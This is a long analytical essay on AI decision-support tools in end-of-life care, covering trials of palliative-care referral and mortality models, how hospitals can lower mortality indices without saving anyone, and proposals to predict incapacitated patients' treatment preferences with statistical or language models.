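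*Effect of an Artificial Intelligence Decision Support Tool on Palliative Care Referral* (2023) reports on a trial of 3,183 hospitalisations. The consultation rate was 44% higher with the tool (rate ratio 1.44, 95% confidence interval 1.11 to 1.92). The odds of returning to hospital were 25% lower within 60 days (odds ratio 0.75, 0.57 to 0.97) and 28% lower within 90 days (0.72, 0.55 to 0.93).

The readmission results need more caution than the consultation result. The researchers called them exploratory and had originally planned to count readmissions within 30 days. The analysis also covered only 1,717 of the 2,544 patients assigned to the tool or to usual care, and losing about a third of the patients can undo the balance that randomisation creates. COVID-19 interrupted the trial for several weeks, and the team discarded about six weeks of data after a fault produced wrong scores, which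 may account for some of the loss.

A drop in readmissions is also hard to interpret when patients are this ill. Patients who die at home after three weeks cannot be readmitted, and those who enter hospice usually aren't. Some of these patients will have avoided a miserable trip to the emergency department, but others may have wanted treatment that only a hospital could give.

### The same idea in primary care

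Mayo then tested the approach on its primary care patients in a second stepped-wedge trial, with results published in 2026. Each week the software listed the 40 highest-scoring patients for palliative care specialists to review. If a specialist thought a referral was appropriate and the patient's clinic was in the intervention group, the specialist wrote to the primary care doctor to recommend it.

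The software scored about 118,000 people and presented 934 of them for review, some more than once. The specialists agreed in 273 of 1,512 reviews, a positive predictive value of 0.18. In development, the model had ranked patients almost perfectly, scoring 0.96 on a measure similar to the AUC. The two results are compatible because only about one in 200 patients had a consultation, so even a very good ranking would put many patients who didn't have one near the top.

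The 18% figure measures how often a specialist wanted a new referral at that moment. Specialists could postpone a case because someone had recently discussed goals with the patient or because her symptoms were already under control, so a rejected patient could still have needs.

In the intervention group, the specialists recommended a consultation for 142 patients. Doctors ordered one for 72, and 37 had completed it by the end of the trial. The researchers measured speed by how long it took for 0.1% of the whole population to reach each stage:

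| Stage | With the tool | Usual care | Probability that the tool was faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultation ordered | 42.8 days | 63.9 days | Over 99% |
| Consultation completed | 60.9 days | 71.8 days | 88% |

Orders clearly came sooner, but the trial was too small to establish whether completed consultations did too. Heinzen and colleagues designed it to detect a doubling of the consultation rate, whereas the times in the table imply a rise of about 18%. Advance care planning notes did not appear sooner, though Mayo's doctors don't use the standard template for them consistently.

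Of the 92 doctors who received a recommendation, 28 answered a survey. Ten said they didn't make a referral because the patient did not want it, which was the most common reason given. Only two said they disagreed with the recommendation. The researchers suspect that many patients confused palliative care with hospice, as some did in the Ohio study. That is plausible, but a patient can also understand the offer and turn it down. The model predicts what doctors ordered for similar patients, the specialists judge whether they would order it now, and neither step involves asking the patient.

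One doctor said some patients and families found the referral easier to accept when told that an algorithm had identified the need. This single comment contrasts with the fear at Penn and Stanford that telling patients about the software would upset them.

### How the trial became a sales pitch

In May 2026 Mayo Clinic and Bayesian Health, a clinical software company, announced a commercial version of the hospital tool. It uses more than 300 variables, including pain scores and previous palliative care, according to the Center to Advance Palliative Care (CAPC). The company says the software keeps learning from clinicians' feedback, which may improve it but could also reinforce clinicians' existing habits.

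To promote the tool, the announcement says the earlier trial produced 44% more "timely" referrals, 25% fewer readmissions at 60 days and 28% fewer at 90 days. It presents reductions in the odds of readmission as reductions in the number of readmissions. If 40% of patients had returned to hospital under usual care, an odds ratio of 0.75 would lower that to 33%, a relative reduction of about 17%. The announcement also doesn't mention that these results were exploratory.

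It also credits the trial with improving quality of life. The published outcomes were consultations, readmissions, length of stay and transfers to intensive care. When planning the trial, the researchers considered measuring quality of life but decided against it because consultations were easier to count. The trial therefore provides no evidence that the tool improves quality of life, though it may well do so.

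Mayo discloses a financial interest in the technology and says any revenue will support its non-profit work. The stated aims include goal-concordant care and fewer "non-beneficial readmissions". A count of readmissions can't show which ones were non-beneficial, and Medicare penalises hospitals for high readmission rates in several conditions, whether or not patients wanted to return. Encouragingly, CAPC reports that Mayo now monitors symptom burden as well as orders, length of stay and readmissions.

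### Whether patients at high risk of death need palliative care

Predicting death instead of referrals avoids copying doctors' past decisions about whom to refer, but it may find the wrong patients. *Looking Beyond Mortality Prediction*, a 2022 survey at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, tested this by asking primary care doctors about their own patients without revealing which ones the software had flagged. The tool combined eight models and flagged a patient if any of them estimated the risk of death within a year at 50% or more. Twenty of the 66 doctors took part.

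| Doctor's view | Flagged as high risk | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Serious illness conversation appropriate | 123 | 56 |
| Not appropriate now | 22 | 83 |

The researchers call this substantial agreement, which is true for the flagged patients, since doctors thought a conversation was appropriate for 85% of them. In most of the 22 cases where the doctors disagreed, they considered the patient stable or fairly robust.

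The bigger problem is that the tool missed many patients who might have benefited from a conversation. Doctors thought one appropriate for 56 of the 139 patients who were not flagged, or 40%. The survey included roughly equal numbers of high-risk and low-risk patients, which suits a comparison but does not reflect an ordinary practice. Suppose a practice has 1,000 patients with similar illnesses and the tool flags 100. At the rates in the survey, doctors would favour a conversation with about 85 of the flagged patients and 363 of the others, so the tool would flag only 19% of the patients they thought should have one. This estimate assumes that the low-risk patients in the survey were typical. The doctors may also have been unusually keen on these conversations, since 13 of the 20 had trained in them.

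Among the 123 patients whose doctors agreed with the software, doctors thought 95% would benefit from advance care planning, but only 28% from a specialist palliative care consultation and 14% from a discussion of hospice. A hospital could reasonably use the software's flag to prompt a conversation about advance care planning. If it used the flag to trigger specialist referrals, most of them would be unnecessary in the judgement of the patients' own doctors.

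### What a fairness check can establish

Katherine Courtright, whose trials of defaults and prompts are described above, said in Relias Media's *Many More Palliative Care Consults With Predictive Analytics* that a model can "level the playing field" by assessing every patient in the same way. Such a model can still work better for some patients than for others, and Courtright also wanted hospitals to check for unintended effects on disparities before using these models widely.

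Fairness checks compare a model's performance across groups, but there are several ways to do that. Suppose a model gives every patient a risk of either 40% or 5%, and both figures are exactly right in two groups of 1,000 people. The hospital flags those at 40%:

| Group | Patients at 40% | Patients at 5% | Deaths flagged | Deaths missed | Share of deaths missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | 800 | 80 | 40 | 33% |
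| B | 100 | 900 | 40 | 45 | 53% |

The model is perfectly calibrated for both groups, yet it misses a third of deaths in group A and more than half in group B. This could happen if people in group B had fewer tests on record, leaving the software less evidence to identify the sickest. A hospital could lower the threshold for group B to catch more of its deaths, but it would then treat patients with the same predicted risk differently, so someone has to choose which kind of equality matters more.

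*Responsible AI in Action* describes a "statistically fair" model at Kaiser Permanente Southern California that predicts death within 12 months. Its developers tested it on a large set of hospital stays and found good calibration and an AUC of 0.87, compared with 0.81 for the commercial score it built on. After the launch, a palliative care specialist reviewed 25 charts and mostly agreed with the flags, but that sample is far too small to compare groups.

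A model that predicts death fairly could still be unfair in identifying who needs care. If one group tends to live for years with badly treated pain, an accurate mortality model will give its members low scores, and they will continue to miss out on care. To detect this, developers would have to compare the scores with patients' own reports of symptoms and unmet needs. The Brigham survey covered more than mortality, but it included only doctors.

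### BJC's alerts

On the day after admission, BJC's software estimates each patient's risk of dying within 30 days. If a high-risk patient has no goals-of-care discussion on record, staff message the doctor in charge. Nathan Moore, a BJC physician, says in Healthcare Innovation's *How BJC HealthCare Got Better at Advanced Care Planning Discussions* that staff ask whether the doctor would like to hold the discussion "or should we do it for you?" He calls this opt-out rather than opt-in. The doctors can also take a four-hour course to practise with actors playing patients.

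Saleska, Moore and colleagues (2025), in *Improving End-of-Life Care through AI-Based Clinical Decision Support*, report on eight hospitals from December 2020 to the end of 2024. Staff identified 13,976 patients, and doctors answered 93% of the messages. Where there had been no earlier discussion, 54% of the doctors who responded chose to hold one and 24% asked the palliative care team to do it. The system-wide results were:

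| Measure | 2021 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Stays with a documented goals-of-care discussion | 1.2% | 6.7% |
| Stays with a palliative care consultation | 2.2% | 3.6% |
| Mortality index | 0.92 | 0.62 |

The response rate is impressive, and a doctor who has just promised a colleague to hold a conversation is probably more likely to do it than one who has dismissed a pop-up. But Moore said that part of the recorded increase in discussions came from standardising how staff document them. The fall in the mortality index looks like the most important result, but it is the hardest to interpret.

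### How a hospital can lower its mortality index without saving anyone

Vizient, a company that compares hospitals' performance, calculates the index by dividing the number of patients who died by the number its model predicted would die. Premier Health's *Understanding Vizient's Risk Adjusted Index* explains the method to hospital staff. An index of 1 means as many patients died as predicted.

Imagine a hospital with 1,000 patients, 30 of whom die there, as expected. It then makes two changes, and neither affects when anyone dies:

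| Situation | Deaths counted | Deaths expected | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 30 | 30 | 1.00 |
| Six dying patients transfer to hospice first | 24 | 30 | 0.80 |
| Staff also record patients' illnesses more fully | 24 | 36 | 0.67 |

The index has fallen by a third, about as much as BJC's. Hospice transfers lower the numerator, hospital deaths, because those patients leave the hospital alive, and fuller records raise the denominator, expected deaths, because they make patients look sicker.

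Hospitals pursue both changes openly. Vizient (2025) published slides from NewYork-Presbyterian Brooklyn Methodist, which had an index of 1.16 in 2021 and responded by working on "hospice conversions" and documentation. *From Prognosis to Purpose* (Andrabi, Ikezuagu and colleagues, 2025), from elsewhere in the same hospital group, presents a tool that lists patients with signs of decline such as malnutrition or pressure injuries. The full title gives the aim as reducing the mortality index, and the slides give the method as "reduce observed mortalities (increase hospice discharges)". The slides also state that staff should ideally align treatment with the wishes of patients and families within 72 hours of admission. One project can serve both aims, but executives see a monthly figure only for the mortality index.

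Many hospitals offer inpatient hospice, in which the patient can stay in the building while the hospital discharges her on paper and a hospice takes over her care. The Hospitalist describes a woman who could no longer make decisions and whose son believed that continued treatment went against her wishes. Her doctor asked the hospice team whether she qualified. A transfer might have been right for her, but it would have removed her death from the hospital's count whether or not her son was right about her wishes.

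A hospital can also avoid admitting the patient. In the Wisconsin Hospital Association's *Improving Mortality Index*, one hospital reports considering "observation" status, which is formally outpatient care, for people who arrived for comfort care and would probably stay fewer than two nights.

Palliative care can greatly affect where people die. Among 6,789 patients with comfort-only orders at four American hospitals, those who saw a palliative care specialist had 60% lower odds of dying in hospital and 2.4 times the odds of leaving with hospice. Hardly any of these patients would have been expected to recover, so the lower hospital mortality must mostly reflect deaths that happened elsewhere.

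The effect of a palliative care or DNR code depends on the mortality measure. Medicare's own measures, which affect hospitals' pay, cover conditions such as heart failure and pneumonia. They count deaths within 30 days of admission wherever they occur, according to a CAPC presentation from about 2020. Transferring a patient to hospice on the fifth day therefore doesn't change whether the death counts. But Medicare excludes patients who were in hospice in the previous year or enter it on the first day of the stay, which gives hospitals a reason to enrol the sickest patients very quickly.

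A comfort-care or DNR code does not remove a death from Medicare's count. It may raise the patient's expected risk, according to *End of Life Care*, a tip sheet from Brundage Group, which advises hospitals on documentation. If a model counts DNR status, a hospital with more DNR orders will have more expected deaths and a better-looking index, even if no patient's treatment or survival has changed.

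Vizient disputes the idea that coding explains good scores. Its *There's No Easy Button For Improving Risk-Adjusted Mortality* compared 102 academic medical centres and found only weak correlations between risk-adjusted mortality and any one factor, including expected mortality. This is a fair reason not to dismiss every good score as a product of coding, but a comparison between hospitals doesn't show what happens when one of them changes its coding. If nearly all of them already code thoroughly, coding will explain little of the difference in their scores, but a hospital that has coded less thoroughly can still gain a lot by catching up. At one academic centre that worked on documentation, the index fell from 1.08 to 0.72 within 21 months.

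### Why BJC's figures can't show that care improved

BJC's programme encourages conversations, many of which lead to comfort care. It seems unlikely to have prevented a third of deaths this way. Moore reports substantial growth in BJC's hospice services, which suggests that part of the fall in the index reflects patients dying outside hospital instead of in it. Better documentation may explain more of the fall.

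Starting in 2021 also affects the comparison, because it was a pandemic year and BJC had already launched the programme in its first hospitals by then. Other hospitals' scores may also have improved. Moore says BJC rose from about the 35th percentile nationally to the 75th, so it did gain on them. But by 2025 the midpoint for community hospitals was an index of 0.72, according to the Wisconsin Hospital Association, so an index of 1 was no longer close to average.

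Comparing one year with another can't separate the software's effect from that of everything else that changed. BJC also trained more than 300 clinicians, added palliative care staff and reorganised how doctors received alerts. Saleska and colleagues credit this combination for the programme's success, and they may well be right. A stepped-wedge rollout across the eight hospitals would have given them a comparison group with little extra effort, since they introduced the programme in stages anyway.

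A control group would help to establish what caused the fall in the index, but not whether patients were better off. To assess that, BJC could start by reporting all deaths within 30 or 90 days of admission, wherever they occurred. If those stayed the same while deaths in hospital fell, the programme had changed where people died, which can benefit someone who wanted to die at home.

### What Penn's prompts saved

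Penn's prompts led to more documented conversations and perhaps less chemotherapy near death. *Spending Analysis of Machine Learning-Based Communication Nudges in Oncology* (Patel, Heintz and colleagues, 2024) examines how the prompts affected costs. It totals Penn's spending during the last six months of life for each of 1,187 high-risk patients from the first trial who had died by December 2020.

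After adjustment, spending was $75 a day lower in the intervention group (confidence interval $14 to $136), or $13,747 per patient. Infused cancer drugs and similar treatments accounted for $45 of the $75. The two groups did not differ in spending on hospital and emergency care, long-term care or hospice.

These savings are too large for the extra conversations to explain. In a commentary, AAHPM's *End-of-Life Healthcare Spending*, from the American Academy of Hospice and Palliative Medicine, points out that 39% of the intervention group had a documented conversation, against 32.6% of the control group. If all the savings came from that difference of 6.4 percentage points, each extra conversation would have saved

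$13,747 / 0.064 ≈ $215,000

But care for patients in the control group cost only about $82,000 each over the six months. Even a saving of about $2,600 per patient, the bottom of the confidence interval, would require each extra conversation to save roughly $41,000, or half the spending on a control patient.

Ravi Parikh, who led the research, told Penn LDI that the savings surprised him and that COVID-19 might account for some of them. He also noted that the savings appeared whether or not a conversation took place, and suggested that the prompts had influenced decisions without leading to a documented talk. Physician's Weekly adds that the two groups differed significantly at the start. If Parikh is right, the prompts' influence could be good or bad for patients. An oncologist who sees a patient on a list of people likely to die may discuss stopping treatment with her and forget to fill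 in the template. Or the oncologist may become less inclined to offer another round of chemotherapy, so that the list changes her treatment without anyone asking her.

Among patients who had a conversation, spending fell from about $330 a day before the first one to $292 a day after it. The drop is more striking than it looks because costs usually rise as death approaches. It doesn't prove that the conversation reduced spending, because doctors often hold these talks when treatment has stopped working. The analysis included only patients who died, so it left out anyone for whom costly treatment had worked.

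### When cheaper care is also better

Hospitals have reasons to like these programmes that are unrelated to patients' wishes. Premier Health explains that one of Medicare's quality schemes can raise or cut a hospital's payments by up to 2%, based on a score that includes mortality. Moore directs BJC's accountable care organisation, a network that can share the savings when its patients cost less than expected. He says that for most patients, with hospice, "the more you get the better", and that the cost difference between patients with and without it is easy for board members to understand.

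In the worst case, a hospital would act on these incentives against its patients' interests. Fierce Healthcare recounts an NBC News investigation which alleged that HCA Healthcare, a large American hospital company, pressed staff to move more patients into end-of-life care, freeing beds and improving quality scores. Some of NBC's sources described an algorithm at certain HCA hospitals that identified patients at high risk of dying. The allegations concern only HCA, and nothing similar has emerged about Mayo, BJC or Penn, but a hospital could use their software for such a policy without changing the code.

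Defenders of the programmes reasonably reply that ordinary medicine has financial incentives too, and that these often favour more treatment. Parikh told Penn LDI that the clinics in the Penn trial probably still had "subtle incentives to give chemotherapy". Infusions near death are expensive, and a patient who would rather be at home gets better and less expensive care when her doctor learns this in time. In the lung cancer trial cited in the opening section, patients given early palliative care had less aggressive treatment and lived longer.

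So a saving is not evidence for or against a programme. If ten patients stop chemotherapy after a prompt, the hospital saves the same amount whether they all wanted to stop or all wanted to continue. To distinguish these cases, researchers would have to record patients' wishes first, as in the trial proposed for Tennessee Oncology's default, and then separate the savings on treatment patients did not want from the savings on treatment they did. They should also ask about pain and count the costs that shift from the hospital to others, such as a daughter's unpaid leave to nurse her mother at home.

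They could also report how often a conversation led to more treatment. Many patients who answered Penn's questionnaire said they would endure a great deal for a chance to live longer, so some honest conversations should end with a patient asking for another round of chemotherapy or a trial of intensive care. A programme that followed patients' wishes would pay for that treatment too, and its managers would have to count it as a success even when it raised costs, readmissions and the mortality index.

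## The patient preference predictor and the patient who cannot speak

The tools described so far predict death or the need for care, but not what the patient wants. The daughter of the widow on the ventilator has to work that out with nothing in writing to go on. Bioethicists have proposed software that would predict her mother's choice. Early proposals based the prediction on the choices of people like her, and more recent ones use her own emails and records.

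### How often relatives guess right

The case for such software starts with how often surrogates mispredict what patients want. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) pooled 16 studies that compared the treatment patients said they would want in hypothetical situations with what their surrogates predicted. Across 151 situations and 19,526 pairs of answers from 2,595 patient-surrogate pairs, the surrogates were right 68% of the time. Surrogates whom patients had chosen themselves were no more accurate, and neither were those who had already discussed the patient's wishes.

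How good 68% is depends on how well guessing would do. A coin toss is right half the time on a yes-or-no question, but patients seldom split evenly, and other ways of guessing can then do better. Suppose a share p of patients want the treatment. Someone who guesses "yes" at random with probability p will be right p² + (1 − p)² of the time, and someone who always gives the more common answer will be right as often as that answer occurs. If p is 70%, the first method is right 58% of the time and the second 70%, so a stranger who said "yes" for every patient would do slightly better than the average relative.

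Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, write that surrogates' accuracy "seems to hover around chance". That estimate is too low if chance means a coin toss, but about right if it means a stranger's guess.

The 68% also comes from people who were well enough to answer questions about an imagined illness. Nobody can run the same test on an unconscious patient, and if she recovers, the experience may have changed her mind.

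Surrogates often find these decisions very distressing. David Wendler, a bioethicist at the US National Institutes of Health who co-wrote the review, told Kusterbeck of Relias Media that relatives who stop treatment can feel responsible for the death, while those who continue it can feel bad about what they put the patient through. Not knowing what the patient would want makes the distress worse. He cited estimates that someone other than the patient makes more than 75% of end-of-life decisions.

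Patients may be less attached to surrogate decision-making than the law implies. In a study that Earp and colleagues cite, only 21.8% of patients still gave priority to involving their family after learning that surrogates often don't know what patients want.

### Predicting from people like the patient

In 2014 Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a patient preference predictor (PPP). Researchers would ask a large, representative sample of the public what treatment they would want in various medical situations, and record facts such as age, sex and insurance status. An algorithm would learn which facts go with which choices. When a patient lost capacity and had left no instructions, staff would enter her details and get a prediction of the choice she would most likely have made, with a confidence level.

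Wendler described to Kusterbeck how a doctor might use the prediction. The doctor would tell the relative that the tool predicts the patient would not want dialysis, and that the team plans to follow the prediction unless the relative has reason to think the patient would want something else. The relative can still overrule the prediction, but it becomes a default, like the referrals at Tennessee Oncology, except that this patient can't decline it herself as the Tennessee patients could by phone.

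A predictor that knows only which group a patient belongs to is most accurate when it gives each group's more common answer. Suppose half of all patients belong to groups that split 80 to 20 on some treatment, and the rest to groups that split 55 to 45. The best possible accuracy is the average of 80% and 55%, or 67.5%, which is about what relatives achieve. But the tool and the relatives would be wrong about different patients. The tool would be wrong about every patient who disagrees with most of her group, while a daughter who knows how stubborn her mother is might predict her choice correctly.

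The philosophers Sharadin and John object that group statistics are the wrong kind of evidence, even when accurate. Lawyers have a similar worry about "naked statistical evidence". A court would not fine a bus passenger for fare-dodging just because 80% of the people on her bus hadn't paid, since the figure shows nothing about what she did. In the strong form of John's argument, a decision for a patient should rest only on the reasons, values and evidence that she took into account or would have, and hardly anyone would count being female and having private insurance as a reason to refuse a ventilator.

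The comparison with a court is imperfect. A court that lacks evidence can let the passenger go, but the widow's doctors must either continue treatment or stop it, and either choice may be the one she would have rejected. If nobody knows anything about her wishes, ignoring the statistics only makes a mistake more likely. The law already relies on a similar statistic when choosing who decides for a patient: it ranks spouses above children because most people would do the same. The objection is much stronger when the statistics conflict with personal evidence, such as the daughter's memory of a conversation. In Wendler's version, that memory takes precedence, provided the daughter is confident enough to speak up.

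### What a Swiss survey could predict

Starke, Schopp and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*, built what they call the first proof of concept of a machine-learning patient preference predictor (PPP). Their data came from 1,811 Swiss participants in the Survey of Health, Ageing and Retirement in Europe. The models predicted whether each person would want cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) if their heart and breathing stopped.

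The researchers trained three models for different uses. The first used only demographic facts, the second used information a hospital would probably have in its records, and the third added more detailed information about the person's own preferences. To test the models, the researchers divided the participants into five groups, trained on four, predicted the answers of the fifth, and repeated this until each group had served as the test.

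All three models were more accurate than the participants' partners. The highest average accuracy was 70.6% (standard deviation 1.3 points), which is similar to or slightly better than the 68% from the 2006 review.

The predictor's accuracy looks less impressive when compared with simply assuming that everyone wants CPR. Meier, Vilpert and colleagues (2023), in *Overestimation of Survival Rates of Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation*, analysed answers from the same Swiss survey, in which 65.2% of respondents wanted CPR. If the 1,811 people split the same way, that assumption would have been right about 65% of the time, and machine learning added five or six percentage points at most.

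Many respondents also answered with a mistaken idea of the odds of surviving CPR. Only 9.3% correctly estimated a 70-year-old's chance of surviving to leave hospital after receiving CPR elsewhere, and those who did were 18 percentage points more likely to refuse it. The survey can't show that knowing the odds caused the refusals. If it did, correcting everyone's estimate would lower the share who want CPR from about 65% to about 49%. A model that predicted the survey answers perfectly would then be wrong about roughly one person in six, because those people would refuse CPR once a doctor explained the odds. Substituted judgement presumably means making the choice the widow would have made after that explanation.

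Her daughter also faces decisions other than CPR, and the study did not test predictions about tracheostomy. *Patient preference predictors revisited*, a commentary on this work, describes a "race" towards ever more personal predictors and argues that they must also be clinically relevant.

### A model tuned on one person

The 2024 paper by Earp and colleagues, including Rid and Wendler, responds to the complaint about group statistics by proposing a personalized patient preference predictor (P4), a language model tuned on one person's own words and records. The paper opens with S, a 26-year-old woman in a persistent vegetative state whose husband and parents disagree about whether she would want tube feeding to continue. A PPP might show that most young women like S would refuse it, while a P4 might predict from S's own writing that she would want it.

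The model could learn from health records, notes of talks with doctors, emails, blog posts, social media, and even shopping and browsing histories. People could also answer questions about treatments or values in advance, or relatives could supply information later. Where there is little personal material, developers could start with a model already trained on population surveys.

Tuning continues the training that produced the language model in the first place. The model reads the patient's text and, at each point, assigns a probability to every possible next word. Training adjusts its parameters to reduce

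loss = −Σ log P(next word | the words before it)

summed over her text, so that the words she actually wrote become more probable. Afterwards the model tends to reproduce her phrasing and opinions. Doctors could then ask it what she would want in a situation she never wrote about.

Developers can give some material more weight by showing it to the model more often. If medical text makes up 2% of the text a patient left, and the model sees it ten times as often as the rest, its share of the training data rises to about 17%. Earp and colleagues suggest choosing such weights by testing which ones give the most accurate predictions. Until someone has done that, a developer has to judge whether a remark to a doctor reveals more about a person than a remark to a friend.

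The P4 would predict which treatment the patient would prefer, how she would want others to make the decision (for instance, how far to involve her family), and how certain and strong these preferences are. At least at first, its predictions would only be advisory, and a surrogate with legal authority would decide how to use them. Patients could say in advance how much weight the predictions should get. The paper leaves open whether they should ever override a surrogate. Some writers it cites have argued that such software should replace relatives if it proves more accurate and less biased.

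*Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (Ahmad, 2025) states that no system of this kind had yet entered clinical practice. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026), accepted in February 2026, reports that the team was still working on its prototype and had not formally tested it. Co-author Walter Sinnott-Armstrong owns a company called Patient Preference Predictors, Inc.

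As evidence that a P4 could work, the 2026 paper cites the Swiss study and an experiment in which researchers interviewed 1,052 people and had a language model answer survey questions on their behalf. Earp and colleagues say that "something like 85% accuracy" would be much better than most surrogates achieve. But the 85% is the model's accuracy divided by the rate at which people repeated their own answers two weeks later. If people repeat 80% of their answers, for example, the model matches 0.85 × 0.80 = 68% of their answers. The comparison with the surrogates' 68% is loose, since survey questions can have more than two possible answers, but the experiment doesn't show that a model would predict 85% of patients' choices correctly.

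### Objections and replies

Earp and colleagues wrote the 2026 paper to answer all the published criticism they knew of, including fifteen responses in the *American Journal of Bioethics*.

Annoni, a critic of the P4, argues that people exercise autonomy by making decisions, so accurately predicting what someone would have decided doesn't respect their autonomy. Earp and colleagues reply that a P4 would at least draw on the patient's own recorded words and behaviour. Annoni is right that a prediction isn't a decision, but the daughter's guess isn't her mother's decision either, and she is still legally expected to guess. His argument is a good reason not to describe a P4 as the patient's voice, but it doesn't show that a daughter is better off without one.

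Starke and Jox, who later worked on the Swiss predictor, objected that a language model can't understand a patient's personal reasons. Earp and colleagues answered that knowing a patient would refuse treatment in a coma is useful even if nobody knows why. They added that a P4 could offer reasons for relatives to assess, such as an old email in which a man said he would never want to live like a friend's father after a stroke. That would help, as long as someone checks the email, but a language model can also produce a convincing reason that had nothing to do with its prediction.

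Schwan, another commentator, drew a larger concession by asking whether the tool should predict what the patient would actually choose or what fits her deeper values. Earp and colleagues prefer the latter. If a man refused intravenous drugs only because he was terrified of needles, they would not want the P4 to refuse them for him. This approach is humane, but somebody has to decide which of a patient's motives are deep values and which are irrational fears. It also makes the tool harder to test, because accuracy studies compare predictions with what people say they would choose.

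Other critics doubt that online traces reveal medical wishes, because people post a flattering version of their lives or avoid saying things that others would condemn. Earp and colleagues reply that some people express themselves more honestly online than in person, and that researchers may be able to recognise them by how often and how personally they post. People can also misrepresent themselves in an advance directive, for example by sounding more religious than they are. These are fair points about sincerity, but they don't establish that sincere posts about other subjects predict a choice about a ventilator, and a 74-year-old may not have posted much. Earp and colleagues would let people exclude social media and rely on interviews, questionnaires and health records.

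Wishes also change. Herington and Kluger, two of the respondents, point out that patients are poor at predicting their own future preferences. Defenders of the P4 reply that it could include material from the last few weeks, whereas a directive may be many years old. But a person's digital records mostly document her life before the illness, and recent material may be scarce because she was too ill to write. Ahmad uses the term "frozen self" error for software presenting outdated values as current ones, and recommends updates marked with their dates. Earp and colleagues accept that doctors should also ask about a patient's present attitudes when she can express any. More data cannot settle how much weight those attitudes should have against her earlier views, which is again the dispute between Dworkin and Jaworska.

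Another worry is that relatives will defer to the tool's prediction. Blumenthal-Barby and colleagues expect families to find it hard to resist something that looks like a direct answer. Earp and colleagues would make the tool optional, counsel families about what it can do, and keep people responsible for the decision. They also think disagreement with the tool can be useful, since a surrogate who has to explain herself may notice that she is following her own needs. An anonymous reviewer warned that relatives might still feel obliged to use an optional tool. Earp and colleagues printed the comment, agreed that the risk was real, and suggested small trials to measure the pressure.

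The reviewer's concern fits the evidence on defaults. Doctors at Tennessee Oncology and in the eleven-hospital trial cancelled only about a tenth of default referrals and orders, and a frightened daughter would probably be even less likely than those doctors to reject a default.

She would often be wrong to give way. Suppose the tool says there is a 70% chance that her mother would refuse a tracheostomy, and the daughter, who like other surrogates is right 68% of the time, thinks she would accept. If their errors are unrelated, the probability of refusal is

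(0.70 × 0.32) / (0.70 × 0.32 + 0.30 × 0.68) ≈ 52%

That is close to 50%. If the daughter had also expected her mother to refuse, the probability would be about 83%. A tool with this accuracy could reassure relatives who agree with it but would give those who disagree little reason to change their minds.

On privacy, Earp and colleagues hope that patients will give permission in advance, and point out that a hospital could run the model on its own computers without sending personal data to a company. However, a P4 is meant for people who left no instructions, and many of them won't have given permission for this either. For these patients, the 2024 paper lists four options without choosing between them: ask the surrogate, use only public information, go ahead without consent, or don't use the tool. Under the first option, the daughter could be asked to approve a search of her mother's private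 messages, some of which may be about the daughter herself.

### Is a prediction any use when there is personal evidence?

In *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, Marchegiani (2026) argues that the proposal has a more basic flaw. A P4 is supposed to be accurate and to base its answer on evidence about the individual. If a patient's records contain evidence that bears directly on the decision, she argues, the patient's family and doctors can read it themselves, and the P4 is unnecessary. If the records contain no such evidence, the model falls back on patterns from its general training. Its prediction may still be correct, but it would be based on what other people are like, which is what the P4 was meant to avoid.

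Her example is Alice, who is unconscious and brain-damaged after a car crash. She may survive on life support, but she would be completely paralysed. In the first version, Alice told a close friend a month earlier that she could imagine nothing worse than being paralysed, brain-damaged and "hooked to a machine". A P4 would probably predict that she would refuse life support. But the original message also shows when she said this, to whom, and that it was part of a long and thoughtful conversation, and tuning discards that information.

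In the second version, Alice never wrote about illness, religion or anything else relevant. The P4 still produces an answer, in the same confident tone and perhaps in Alice's own style, and her family can't tell that it has no basis in her life. Marchegiani considers this worse than a PPP, because everyone knows that a PPP relies on statistics about other people.

In the third version, the evidence conflicts. Alice has spent most of her life in a church that regards withdrawing life support as a sin, and has often said she agrees. Recently she told a friend she had doubts, but repeated the old view to her family because she feared their judgement. A model that learns from word patterns will probably predict the view she has expressed more often. Giving more weight to recent or private messages wouldn't help, because both views appear in recent private messages.

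Marchegiani would replace the P4 with a patient preference retriever, which finds what the patient said instead of predicting what she would say. The software splits her messages and records into short passages and converts each into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. It turns the doctor's question into two statements, one for the treatment and one against, and finds the passages closest in meaning to each. The family sees the exact words, with dates and links to the originals.

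Her argument is convincing when the evidence is clear, because no daughter should have to trust a model's summary of a message she could read. It is weaker when the evidence is partial, as it often will be. Suppose the widow never mentioned ventilators, but her records contain five small clues, such as that she turned down a knee operation and hated depending on her neighbours. Suppose also that each clue is 1.5 times as common among people who would refuse a tracheostomy as among people who would accept one. If the odds of refusal start at even and the clues are independent, together they raise the odds to 1.5⁵, or about 7.6 to 1, a probability of 88%. No single clue would have persuaded anyone, and relatives reading all five might not see how strong they are together.

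Marchegiani could reply that the figure of one and a half has to come from other people's choices, so the prediction is really a PPP. The prediction does rely on other people, but so does the daughter when she interprets her mother's remark about being a burden, since she learned what people mean by it partly from knowing others. The clues are still facts about her mother's life, which her mother chose and expressed. A prediction can therefore use both individual evidence and general knowledge, which the dilemma barely allows for.

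One experiment suggests that partial evidence can help modestly. *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?* reports that GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, correctly predicted about 70% of people's choices between two treatments after seeing other choices they had made. None of the earlier answers settled the new question, so the prediction wasn't unnecessary in Marchegiani's sense. In a separate test that varied the number of examples, accuracy was 53% with five, barely better than chance, and 64% with ten, after which it levelled off. The model also did better when the options differed more obviously, so it was least reliable on the close decisions where a family would most want help. Newer models might do better, but they would need testing on real end-of-life decisions.

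Marchegiani accepts that accuracy is an empirical question. She thinks a P4 would have to be significantly more accurate than her retriever to justify being less transparent.

The retriever has weaknesses too. It exposes private messages word for word, including other people's secrets, as Marchegiani acknowledges. It also sorts statements into evidence for and against life support, which requires interpretation. In her sample output for Alice, registering as an organ donor counts as evidence against life support, and "My faith is a big part of who I am" counts as evidence for it. Yet many organ donors would want every chance of survival, and plenty of religious people would refuse machines. A grieving family may not notice that the software has already made these interpretations.

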